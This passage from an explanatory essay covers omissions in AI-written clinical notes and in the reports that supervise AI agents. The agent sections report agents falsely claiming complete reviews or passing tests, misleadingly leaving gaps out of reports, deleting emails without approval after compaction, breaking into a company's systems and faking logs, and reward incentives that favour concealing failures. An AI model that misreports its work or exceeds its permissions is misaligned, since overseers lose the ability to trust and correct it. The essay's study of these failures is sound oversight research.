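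Whether passing them is a mistake depends on how people read the note. Across the benchmark, the surviving statement was under a different heading in 55 of 61 cases. In 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment or plan, where a doctor who reads to the end would find it.

Fox and colleagues suggest scoring each section separately. The list would then record which section each fact belongs in, and the checker would look for the fact only there, for example by checking whether the examination section mentions the patient's tender abdomen. This is untested, and it could cause many false alarms if doctors disagree about where facts belong. *Objectify, Don't Delete* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI-written clinical notes, has a separate check for a related fault, in which a sentence from the doctor's assessment ends up in the patient's history.

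### False statements need their own check

A coverage score can't detect an invented fact. A note that includes all 38 facts on the list has 100% coverage even if it also contains an invented penicillin allergy. An invented fact can even raise a lower score if it resembles something on the list.

The results fit this explanation. On commission errors, the pipeline's coverage score had a paired discrimination of 0.661, while the eight ordinary judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94. In a small test with ten invented facts, the pipeline scored 0.300, so it usually gave the higher score to the note with the invention. It did better on ten altered facts (0.700), probably because altering a fact also removes the original. Ten cases of each kind are too few to measure the difference precisely.

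The single prompt doesn't have this weakness. With it, the judge compares the transcript and the note in both directions, and it scored 0.978 on commission errors.

Other researchers separate the detection of omissions and hallucinations from the start. *Objectify, Don't Delete* checks for omissions fact by fact and for hallucinations sentence by sentence, as part of a set of evaluators that can run independently. *CARE*, a system for medical summaries by Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), also has a separate detector for each. Fox and colleagues, whose measurements led them to conclude that the two tasks should be separated, note that CARE was designed that way.

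*CARE* also calibrates its flags using *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that use labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps the rate of a chosen kind of error within a set limit. Suppose a hospital has 99 notes that clinicians have confirmed as complete, and a detector gives each note a score, with higher scores indicating a more likely omission. To limit false alarms to 10%, the hospital sorts the 99 scores from lowest to highest and flags only new notes that score above the 90th. If a new complete note comes from the same population as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall at any rank among them, so the chance that it exceeds the 90th is at most 10%.

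This could replace the trial and error that Fox and colleagues needed on real notes, but the guarantee holds only while new notes resemble the labelled ones. A threshold set on carefully repaired notes would fail on a commercial scribe's notes, as the single prompt's threshold did. The guarantee also limits only one kind of error, so a detector that can't tell complete notes from incomplete ones can meet a 10% limit on false alarms and still miss 90% of the omissions.

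Adding a check for false statements raises the pipeline's $0.45 cost by about half a cent, or roughly 1%. The check is one call to an ordinary judge, used only to determine whether the transcript supports the note.

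## How many omissions human reviewers catch, with and without a model's critique

An automatic check is worth running only if it finds omissions that human reviewers would miss, so its value depends on how many they catch without it. Clinical studies report both the share of recorded errors that are omissions and the share of omissions that reviewers catch, and the two are easy to confuse.

The first figure depends partly on the second, because an audit records only the errors that somebody noticed. Let O and C be the true numbers of omissions and commission errors in a set of notes, and let p and q be the shares of each that the auditors catch. Then

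recorded share of omissions = O × p / (O × p + C × q)

Suppose the notes contain 60 omissions and 40 commission errors, and the auditors catch 30% of the omissions and 60% of the commission errors. They would record 18 omissions and 24 commission errors, so omissions would make up 43% of the recorded errors instead of the true 60%. If they caught 30% of both kinds, the recorded share would be correct at 60%, but they would still miss 70 of the 100 errors. So even when an audit finds mostly omissions, we can infer little about how many omissions the auditors missed.

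### What clinical audits count

Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. Both figures depend on how the auditors worked as well as on what the software did.

The 54% comes from Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*. They turned 11 real outpatient visits into scripts. Medical residents read the doctor's part aloud to one of two commercial AI scribes, then looked for errors in the draft notes. They found 127 errors in 44 notes. One note recorded an ear examination but omitted which ear was examined.

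The 86.3% figure comes from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024). Members of the research team each chose the facts they considered crucial in 14 simulated consultations, then pooled their choices into a checklist for each case. GPT-4 wrote three notes per case from a one-line prompt that named a standard format but specified no content. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case when scored against the checklists, compared with 2.9 errors per note in the audit by Biro and colleagues.

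The software also differed, so the checklists can't account for the whole eightfold gap. But pooling everyone's choices produces a long checklist, and each entry is another chance to record an omission. The omissions include a recommendation to admit a patient with pneumonia to hospital, which one note left out, and a patient's lack of appetite, which another left out.

The third audit, by Anderson and colleagues (2025), tested scribes on simulated outpatient visits, and its share lies within the same range.

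*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations mentioned in the first section, used a much looser method. Ten physicians tried a tool that summarised patients' earlier notes, and the physicians could add comments in their own words. Both figures are counts of comments, so they include only problems that a physician noticed and chose to write about.

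The number of comments about missing content depends on how the comments are sorted. Kahl and colleagues put another 27 in a separate category for technical limits, mainly because the tool could read only about 8,000 tokens at once and so left out whole notes. Adding these would raise the number to as many as 73. The tool ran the original GPT-4 from March 2023, and current models can read far more text. However, the limit doesn't explain every omission. One physician complained that a summary left out a patient's kidney transplant assessment, which was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

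Omissions can also be a minority of a scribe's errors. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories, and compared 2,160 data points with a human record. The scribe got 46 wrong, usually by entering incorrect information, such as the wrong date of birth or drug strength, rather than by leaving information out.

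| Audit | How reviewers identified omissions | Omissions as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, scribe A | Residents reviewed draft notes | 83% (55 of 66) |
| Biro and colleagues, scribe B | Residents reviewed draft notes | 54% (33 of 61) |
| Kernberg and colleagues | Raters used a checklist of expected facts | 86.3% |
| Kahl and colleagues | Physicians volunteered comments | 90% (46 of 51, counting only missing information and hallucinations) |
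| *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* | Researchers compared fixed data points | 22% (10 of 46) |

A medication history has predictable entries, such as the drug's name, strength and dose, so a scribe will probably write something for each one, even if it is wrong. A free-text note has fewer predictable entries, so a fact can be missing without leaving a blank. This would explain the low share in the last row, although the difference could also come from the video or the particular scribe.

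The two commercial scribes in the first two rows made almost the same number of errors, but their shares differ by 29 percentage points. Scribe B omitted less but produced 15 pieces of irrelevant or misplaced text, compared with 4 from scribe A. If that text weren't counted as errors, scribe B's share would be 72% (33 of 46).

### Counting summaries instead of errors

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 summarised the doctor's notes from 100 emergency visits, and two emergency medicine residents independently reviewed each summary. They found an omission in 47% of the summaries, a hallucination in 42% and an inaccuracy, meaning something the notes contradicted, in 10%.

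Omissions are the most common error here by a much smaller margin than in the audits that counted errors. One reason is that a summary with five omissions counts only once. Another is that the reviewers counted a missing fact only if they considered it relevant to the summary, which is closer to what a reader needs than a checklist of everything several people thought crucial.

The hallucination figure is also somewhat inflated. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes before the test, and the model sometimes filled the gaps. This was the most common type of hallucination, with 15 cases, and it would be rarer in ordinary use.

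GPT-3.5-turbo wrote longer summaries than GPT-4, with a median of about 370 words compared with 235, but 50% of its summaries still had an omission.

An emergency physician then scored the potential harm of each error in GPT-4's summaries from 0 to 7. Omissions averaged 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so most errors were minor. Two omissions scored 4, the level for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the emergency response for a stroke, and another left out an eye pressure measurement. The error with the highest score, 6, was a hallucination that attributed a patient's vertigo to a stroke when the diagnosis was migraine.

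The effect of the reporting standard is clearest when different reviewers check the same notes. Fox and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Bergman and colleagues all worked for the company whose product they were testing, but they published both figures. The figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how much the standard changes the count of omissions alone.

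For their tests on real notes, Fox and colleagues used an audit of three commercial scribes. The audit had a stricter standard than most, because a panel of models had to verify every reported problem. Of 565 notes, 177 had at least one verified problem, and 87 of those (49%) had a verified omission. Fox and colleagues think this method probably undercounts omissions.

Omissions are therefore a large share of the errors in AI-written clinical notes, and usually the largest. Their percentage depends too much on the counting method to compare products across studies.

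### Do people omit less?

A model's omission rate is hard to interpret without the rate for the people who would otherwise write the summary. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and family doctors each summarise 70 invented patient records in about 100 words. Three other doctors then rated each summary with the full record available, and rated GPT-4's summaries better at not omitting important information.

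The same doctors rated the human summaries higher overall, at 7.39 out of 10 compared with 7.00 for GPT-4's. They agreed that a summary had no superfluous content in 91.9% of ratings for human summaries and 40.5% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 seems to have omitted less partly because it was less selective about what it included.

The ratings were meant to be blind, but the doctors correctly guessed whether a person or a model had written the summary about 90% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced the scores. They also gave general ratings without first listing the important facts. The result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 omits less than doctors do, but it is a good reason not to assume that human summaries are complete.

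The human authors took a median of just over seven minutes to read a record before writing. An ordinary appointment with a family doctor in the UK lasts ten minutes, so a doctor who has to reread the record to check a summary loses most of the time the summary was meant to save.

### How many omissions reviewers find

To measure how many omissions reviewers catch, researchers have to know where the omissions are. The most direct test is another study by Biro and colleagues, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients and asked primary care physicians to review the drafts. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

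Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers themselves, but they collected the other published figures they could find.

| Reviewers | What they looked for | Source alongside? | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care physicians | Planted omissions in drafted replies | No | About 25% to 33% |
| Clinicians in the work on CARE by Bedi and colleagues | Omissions | Yes | 50.4% |
| Twelve radiologists in a study by Shen and colleagues (2026) | Missing words in radiology reports | Not needed | 42% to 92%, mean 61.8% |

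The radiologists had the easiest task, because the rest of a report can reveal that a word is missing. If the findings section reads "There is evidence of a fracture" and the conclusion reads "Normal study," a careful reader will suspect that "no" is missing from the findings. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy contains no such contradiction. Individual radiologists' results also varied widely, so one reviewer's performance is a poor predictor of another's.

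The clinicians in the second row missed about half of the omissions, even though they could compare the text with its source and so find omissions that aren't apparent from the text alone. Fox and colleagues call their figure an optimistic upper bound, presumably because few clinicians have the source open for every note they sign.

The physicians who reviewed drafted replies had neither advantage. They had to work out what the reply should contain from the patient's question and their own knowledge. Their lower detection rate fits this explanation, but the three studies also differ in their reviewers, documents and kinds of omission. A fair test of the source's effect would give the same notes to two groups of reviewers and show the source to only one.

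Fox and colleagues also mention two physicians who judged whether clinical texts from MEDEC contained an error, with accuracies of 0.81 and 0.69. These figures don't belong in the table because they concern wrong statements, not omissions, and because accuracy also counts texts correctly judged to be free of errors.

Fox and colleagues' own automatic methods caught a similar share of planted omissions to the physicians. But Fox and colleagues don't give false-alarm rates for any of these human reviewers, so we can't tell whether the physicians or the automatic methods did better. None of the human figures covers omitted facts that the note restates elsewhere, so people might miss those as often as the automatic methods do.

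### Do people neglect what is missing?

In their audit of scribes, Biro and colleagues argue that omissions may be the hardest errors for clinicians to find. A clinician who reads a false statement only has to recognise that it is wrong, but has to recall a detail of the consultation to notice an omission, which is harder after seeing several other patients. Kahl and colleagues also state that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they didn't measure this.

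Experiments in psychology support the idea that people notice what is present more easily than what is missing. In the late 1960s, Jenkins and Sainsbury trained pigeons with two displays that differed only in one feature, such as a dot. The pigeons learned the difference easily when the display with the dot signalled food, but had much more trouble when the display without the dot signalled food. Newman, Wolff and Hearst also found this *feature-positive effect* in people, and reported it in *The Feature-Positive Effect in Adult Human Subjects* (1980).

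A second line of research is closer to the problem of judging a summary. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start, including a category for all other causes, and asked how often each caused the failure. When the diagram left out several of the main causes, people increased the share of the "other" category far too little to account for them. Professional mechanics made the same mistake.

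Consumer researchers call this kind of insensitivity *omission neglect*. People tend to judge a product by the features its description mentions, without allowing enough for those it leaves out. The effect is weaker when people know the type of product well, or when something draws their attention to the missing feature, such as a second description that includes it.

In the study of drafted replies, physicians caught omissions as often as objective errors, which I think is consistent with the psychological experiments. Those experiments measure how much an absence affects what people learn or judge, whereas the study compares how often physicians detect two kinds of planted error. Its result therefore depends on how obvious the researchers made each kind.

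Reviewers usually catch false statements more easily than omissions, but the missing source may also have removed that difference. Reviewers who have the source can check each statement against it. Without it, they have to rely on memory or judgement to find either kind of error. Physicians also know what a reply about a common problem should contain, so they can think of missing advice without a prompt. If this explanation is right, giving reviewers the source should help them find false statements more than it helps them find omissions.

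Fox and colleagues conclude that human reviewers miss omissions "but not selectively", though they caution that the comparison is only indicative. The caution deserves more weight than the conclusion, because one study of a different task can't establish that people reviewing clinical notes, or any other summaries, find omissions as easily as false statements.

People who know a source well can often say what its summary leaves out. For *FABLES* (2024), Kim and colleagues recruited annotators who had already read recently published books and asked them to assess summaries of those books by the models of the time. The annotators criticised the summaries for omitting important events, characters and other parts of the story, and the researchers found that the summaries gave too much weight to the end of the book. The annotators' comments show which omissions they noticed, but not what proportion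 they caught, because nobody knew how many important omissions there were.

### How a critique supplies the missing candidate

Omissions are hard to find because a reviewer can ask about a missing fact only after thinking of it, as Chen and colleagues' argument about answer keys shows. A critique can help by naming a possible omission. The reviewer can then confirm that the source establishes the fact, confirm that the summary lacks it, and decide whether the reader needs it.

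In the invented hospital stay from the first section, Summary A leaves out a blood test that the patient needs within a week. If a critique points this out, the reviewer can search the record for the test, check whether the summary mentions it, and consider whether the family doctor has to arrange it. This takes much less time than searching the whole record for omissions. But the summary may still be incomplete after the reviewer rejects a critique or fixes the problem it identifies.

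The best-known early test is *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) by Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI. They trained language models to criticise short summaries that answered a question about one topic in a passage. The critiques could concern coverage (whether the summary lacked relevant information from the passage), accuracy or coherence. Human evaluators found more flaws with the model's critiques than without them, including in summaries that people had written to mislead.

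The main result combines flaws of every kind, so it doesn't show how much the critiques helped with omissions. The question about one topic also made coverage easier to judge by limiting what the summary had to include. An evaluator reading a critique of a general summary has to decide whether the missing fact matters, which is harder.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, 2024), a newer study from OpenAI, tested model critiques of computer code. The models found more bugs than human reviewers, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a model made fewer of these false reports than the model did alone. This supports having a person check the critiques, although finding a bug in code is a different task from noticing that a summary lacks a fact.

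### What can go wrong with a critique

Reviewers often disagree about whether a critique is right. In a second 2026 study by Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, ten clinicians judged whether an automatic judge's flags pointed to genuine errors. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two clinicians who assessed the omissions proposed by Lin and colleagues' detector also disagreed about many of them. Even when a critique leads two reviewers to the same missing fact, they may disagree about whether the summary needed it.

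A critique can also lead a reviewer to accept something they would otherwise have dismissed. This may have happened to the physician in Fox and colleagues' study, who accepted many more missing facts as critical once he had read the pipeline's reasons. The reasons may have alerted him to consequences he had overlooked, or they may simply have sounded convincing. Fox and colleagues count only blind checks as measurements and treat checks where the reviewer can see the verdict as endorsements.

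A fact flagged as missing may appear elsewhere in the summary. In their audit of commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues examined 40 proposed omissions that the panel had refused to verify. In about a quarter of them, the panel refused because the note restated the fact elsewhere. That share is uncertain, since it was zero in an earlier sample of 15, but these cases are a reason for reviewers to search the whole summary before adding a fact.

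The largest risk may be that reviewers stop looking for omissions themselves. Suppose a reviewer working alone catches 30% of omissions, and a model's critiques correctly identify 40%. If the reviewer accepts every correct critique and keeps searching as before, and the omissions each misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58%. If they tend to overlook the same facts, the total will be lower.

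Now suppose the reviewer reads only the critiques and accepts three quarters of the correct ones. The combined detection rate is then 0.75 × 0.4 = 30%, no better than the reviewer's rate alone. The review would take less time, but the reviewer might be more confident in the result despite catching no more omissions.

Reviewers could reduce this risk by writing down what they expect the summary to contain and checking it themselves before they read the critiques. To test whether this works, researchers could plant two omissions in each summary and provide a critique that names only one. If these reviewers caught the other omission less often than reviewers who saw no critique, that would show the critique had made them search less.

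## Omissions in reports used to supervise AI systems

People who supervise an AI system often read a short account of its work because the full record is too long. An *agent* is a language model that carries out a task by reading files, running commands and using other tools. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. In a typical session, the agent took 59 actions and made four claims in its final report.

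### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, an early example from OpenAI, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could read only about 2,000 tokens at once, so it summarised short passages, then summarised the joined summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left.

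During training, raters compared each summary only with the text the model had just read, which above the lowest level was itself a set of summaries. This took much less reading than rating summaries of whole books directly, which would have cost over 50 times as much per rating. But a rater at the top could not notice that a lower level had already lost a fact. When other people read 40 whole books and rated the final summaries, the scores were significantly lower than for any single step. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors building up from level to level.

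Suppose each level keeps 90% of the vital facts it receives, and every kind of fact is equally likely to survive. Three levels then keep 73% of the original facts (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), and ten levels keep 35%.

Real losses are rarely independent. A model tends to select the same kinds of content each time, so a fact that survives one level is more likely than average to survive the next. Suppose half the vital facts are of a kind that has a 98% chance of surviving each level, and the other half are of a kind that has an 82% chance. The average is still 90%, but after three levels 94% of the first half survive and only 55% of the second.

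The loss can also be worse when a detail's importance depends on other parts of the book. Wu and colleagues give the example of resentment that builds up through small details across a novel. Each detail is too minor to include in its chapter's summary, so the summary of the whole book misses the theme, even though every chapter summary looks reasonable. A clue in a mystery may be left out for a similar reason, because its importance becomes clear only later in the book.

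### Instructions that disappear during the work

Agents also rely on summaries of their own work. When a long task nearly reaches the limit on how much text a model can take in, the software running the agent has a model summarise the work so far, discards the original text and continues from the summary. This is called *compaction*.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on or wrapping the original. The rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65.

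If each rule had the same independent 31% chance of disappearing at each summary, about 2.9 would be missing by the tenth. Rules disappeared more slowly than that, probably because the models differed. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 were missing an average of 0.51 rules, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing 2.73, even though the prompt asked for constraints that should persist.

Test results may not show this loss. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction did not measurably change task scores. Salle and colleagues suggest that an agent can recover most of what it needs by rereading its files, but that a rule may exist only in the conversation. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

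In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had lost one of her instructions and deleted her emails. She had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked on a test inbox for weeks. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, and she wrote in a post reproduced on Simon Willison's blog that the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting emails and kept going when she told it to stop. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also presents the case as her report, so all three accounts rely on her description.

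An experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) supports her explanation. The researchers gave an agent using the open model gpt-oss-120b a similar task 100 times. It deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards deleted some without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the instruction survived. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, with the same summary and mailbox, deletions fell from 30 sessions to 13. Keeping an instruction in view helps, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

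Across a wider set of tests, Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average, whereas Salle and colleagues found that 81% survived in real coding sessions. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open models and usually added a single instruction to a very long history, which probably explains much of the difference. Loss rates from one system are therefore a poor guide to loss rates in another.

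### Findings that lose their limits

A summary can also keep a finding but drop its conditions. In *Royal Society Open Science*, Peters and Chin‐Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the 200 scientific abstracts and 100 full medical articles being summarised.

A conclusion counted as broad if it described a whole category of people without a number or a word such as "many", used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. One original reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option", leaving out the doses, the comparison and the duration.

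The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for 100 medical abstracts. Of the abstracts themselves, 20% had one.

| Summariser | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the abstracts, it nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin‐Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in 40% of its summaries, twice the rate in the originals, and the test narrowly missed significance.

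For the full articles, the researchers also had summaries by experts who write for a medical digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (4.85, interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

These figures include changes that may do little harm. Rewriting "coffee did not increase" as "coffee does not increase" is enough to make a conclusion count as broad, and the researchers didn't judge whether the evidence supported the wider claim. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may no longer hold. Still, if a summary changes "The agent deleted no files in 40 test runs" to "The agent does not delete files", a supervisor reading it can't tell how little testing supports the claim.

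### What agents leave out of their final reports

The material summarised in these examples has little to do with the summariser's own performance, but an agent's final report describes the agent's own work, including any failures. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and compared each report with the agent's log. They tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on five tasks such as a security audit and a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's reading limit, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

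The test of completeness was lenient, since seeing one distinctive line of a file counted as opening it. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Of the reports from those 774 runs, 152 stated that the review was incomplete, 409 falsely claimed that it was complete, and 213 did neither.

A check for false statements could catch the 409 but not the 213. The balance varied greatly between models:

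| Model | Incomplete reviews | Gap admitted | Gap left out | Complete review falsely claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |

A supervisor who counted only false claims would rank Grok-4.6 as by far the most honest of the three models. But it falls behind Claude Opus 5 when unreported gaps in the reviews are also counted. Grok-4.6's reports were misleading in 62 of its 82 incomplete reviews (76%), compared with 36 of 61 (59%) for Claude Opus 5.

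Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents missed 32% of them when they opened every file, 42% when they didn't mention a gap in their review, and 58% when they falsely claimed a complete review. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (77%), but their readers knew to look further. The tasks were designed to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

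Delegating part of the work to other agents improved coverage, but it did not make the reports that remained incomplete more honest. Across six models, between 83% and 100% of those reports were still misleading. Delegation also adds another level of summary, and Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, where the company acknowledges that the model can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them. They also cite OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6, which lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

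In ordinary coding sessions, final reports mentioned only about one action in eleven. Most of the other actions probably didn't belong in the reports, since developers don't want a list of every file search. More seriously, one report stated "All tests pass" when the agent had run no tests and the log contained only text searches of the test files. Other reports claimed code uploads that don't appear in the log.

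A sparse report also did not reliably indicate a problem with the agent's code. Reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions in sessions where developers later had to change or remove its code than in other sessions.

### Accident or strategy?

An omission is accidental if the report's author would have left out the fact regardless of its effect on the reader, and strategic if the author left it out because of that effect. Identifying each kind requires different evidence.

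Accident is the natural explanation for an omission when the agent no longer had the fact, as after compaction, or when it omits welcome and unwelcome facts of equal importance equally often. To show that an omission was strategic, researchers need evidence that the agent had the fact and that its choice to omit it depended on the reader. They could plant the same failed test in two logs, one of the agent's own work and one of a colleague's, and tell some agents that the reader will check the log. If agents omit only their own failures, and mostly when they don't expect the reader to check, accident is a poor explanation.

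A third possibility, between these two, is that training has taught a model to write reports that sound finished, without considering any particular reader. Such a model might omit its own failures more often than a colleague's, but telling it that its report will be checked should make less difference.

In the file reviews, the agents' own records showed which files they had opened, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. But Smyth and colleagues didn't vary what the agents expected of the reader, and they draw no conclusion about intent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that when an agent departed from its plan, its report tended to follow the order of the plan instead of the order of its actions (rank correlation 0.55). They caution that this doesn't show intent either, since a model might use the plan as an outline.

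It is also unclear why the rules were lost from the summaries. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, the agents that broke the rules began doing so before the first compaction, so the loss can't explain why they started. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary.

The clearest sign of strategic misreporting comes from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, which found that agents that expected a scorer to inspect their logs tried out ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 logs showed clear evidence of faked actions. This was an extreme case and involved falsification rather than omission, so it can't show how often ordinary omissions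 are strategic.

### How a reward can favour leaving things out

Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs that a grader rates highly. Suppose a grader takes off 10 points for a false statement it catches and 10 for an omission it notices, but catches 90% of false statements and notices only 10% of omissions. (Many of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes noticed fewer than that.)

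Suppose an agent is 80% sure that its change to a program caused a fault. If it reports this, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 points. If it leaves this out, the expected penalty is 0.8 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points. The agent does better by leaving it out, even though the statement is probably true and both errors carry the same penalty.

More generally, let p be the chance that a statement is true, c the chance that the grader catches a false statement and d the chance that it notices an omission. With equal penalties, including the statement pays only if

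p > c / (c + d)

Here the threshold is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%. If the grader noticed 60% of omissions, it would fall to 60%.

A model can have an incentive to omit an unwelcome fact even when it is certain of that fact. Suppose a model loses 3 points for admitting that it left files unread, because the work looks worse. Saying nothing loses an expected 0.1 × 10 = 1 point, and falsely claiming to have read everything loses an expected 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the model scores best by saying nothing.

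However, Smyth and colleagues found that false claims were about twice as common as silence, a pattern this reward wouldn't produce. A grader that can't see the log may rarely catch false claims about the work. If it catches only 10% of them, the expected penalty for a false claim is no larger than the penalty for silence, and the false claim may earn a better rating. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of training on human feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what happened, and calls one of the resulting problems "deceptive inflation".

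Several training experiments are relevant to the part of the argument about doubtful facts. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), models rewarded for accuracy learned to avoid errors by giving overly brief or uninformative answers. Rewarding them for making more claims made their answers longer but also led to the lowest accuracy on three tests.

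A reward for detail can also lead to padding. Models in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) raised their scores for accuracy and detail by adding true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance reduced the problem. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding only coverage of a rubric made answers more complete but also wordier and less accurate. On one set of medical questions, a judge preferred these answers to the original model's in only 10.6% of comparisons. When the reward also required each part of the answer to be necessary and correct, the preference rate rose to 68.0%, with similar coverage.

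*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards a model for covering a checklist of verified facts. The checklist comes from the model's own earlier answers, so the model isn't penalized for omitting a fact that those answers never mentioned. The incomplete answer keys that Chen and colleagues studied have the same problem.

None of these experiments tests whether a model omits facts that make its own work look bad. Researchers could test this by planting failures in agents' tasks and training two copies of a model, one with a grader that reads only the report and one with a grader that also reads the log. If the argument is right, the first copy should learn to report fewer of its failures than the second.

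OpenAI's experience suggests that a narrow fix may not be enough. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and responded by rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete file reviews.

### Required fields in the report

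A supervisor can require every report to state which tests the agent ran, what the results were, which files it didn't open, where it departed from its instructions, and what it did without being asked. The supervisor can then see if a field is blank, and a wrong entry is a false statement that someone can check against the log.

The best evidence for this comes from *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which found that when a tool failed, agents made up a value or invented a reason for withholding one in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave agents a way to report the failure cut this rate about tenfold and left a fixed marker that a simple program could find.

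Fields should ask for something specific, such as a list of unopened files, because a general request is less effective. The prompt in the file reviews asked agents to explain the scope of their work, but in more than a quarter of the incomplete reviews, the agent still did not mention the gap. Even specific fields cover only the problems that their designer thought of.

### Fact lists from someone other than the author

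An independent list doesn't depend on the agent to report a problem. For file reviews, a program can compare the assigned files with the log and list those the agent never opened, which is how Smyth and colleagues found the gaps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest flagging any claim of success when the log shows no action that verifies it, which would catch "All tests pass" when no test ran.

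Wang and colleagues used the same principle to protect instructions. A small model read only the user's messages, copied any standing instructions to a separate list and attached the list to each compacted summary. Between 90% and 95% of the instructions survived, compared with 1% to 12% in the summaries alone. With the list, agents chose the instruction-following option 93% to 96% of the time, up from about 54%.

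These successes involve facts that are easy to recognise. Listing every important event in a long log is much harder, and enumerate-then-check still missed most planted omissions in clinical notes. If the same model writes the report and the list, it may leave the same things out of both.

### Random checks of the source

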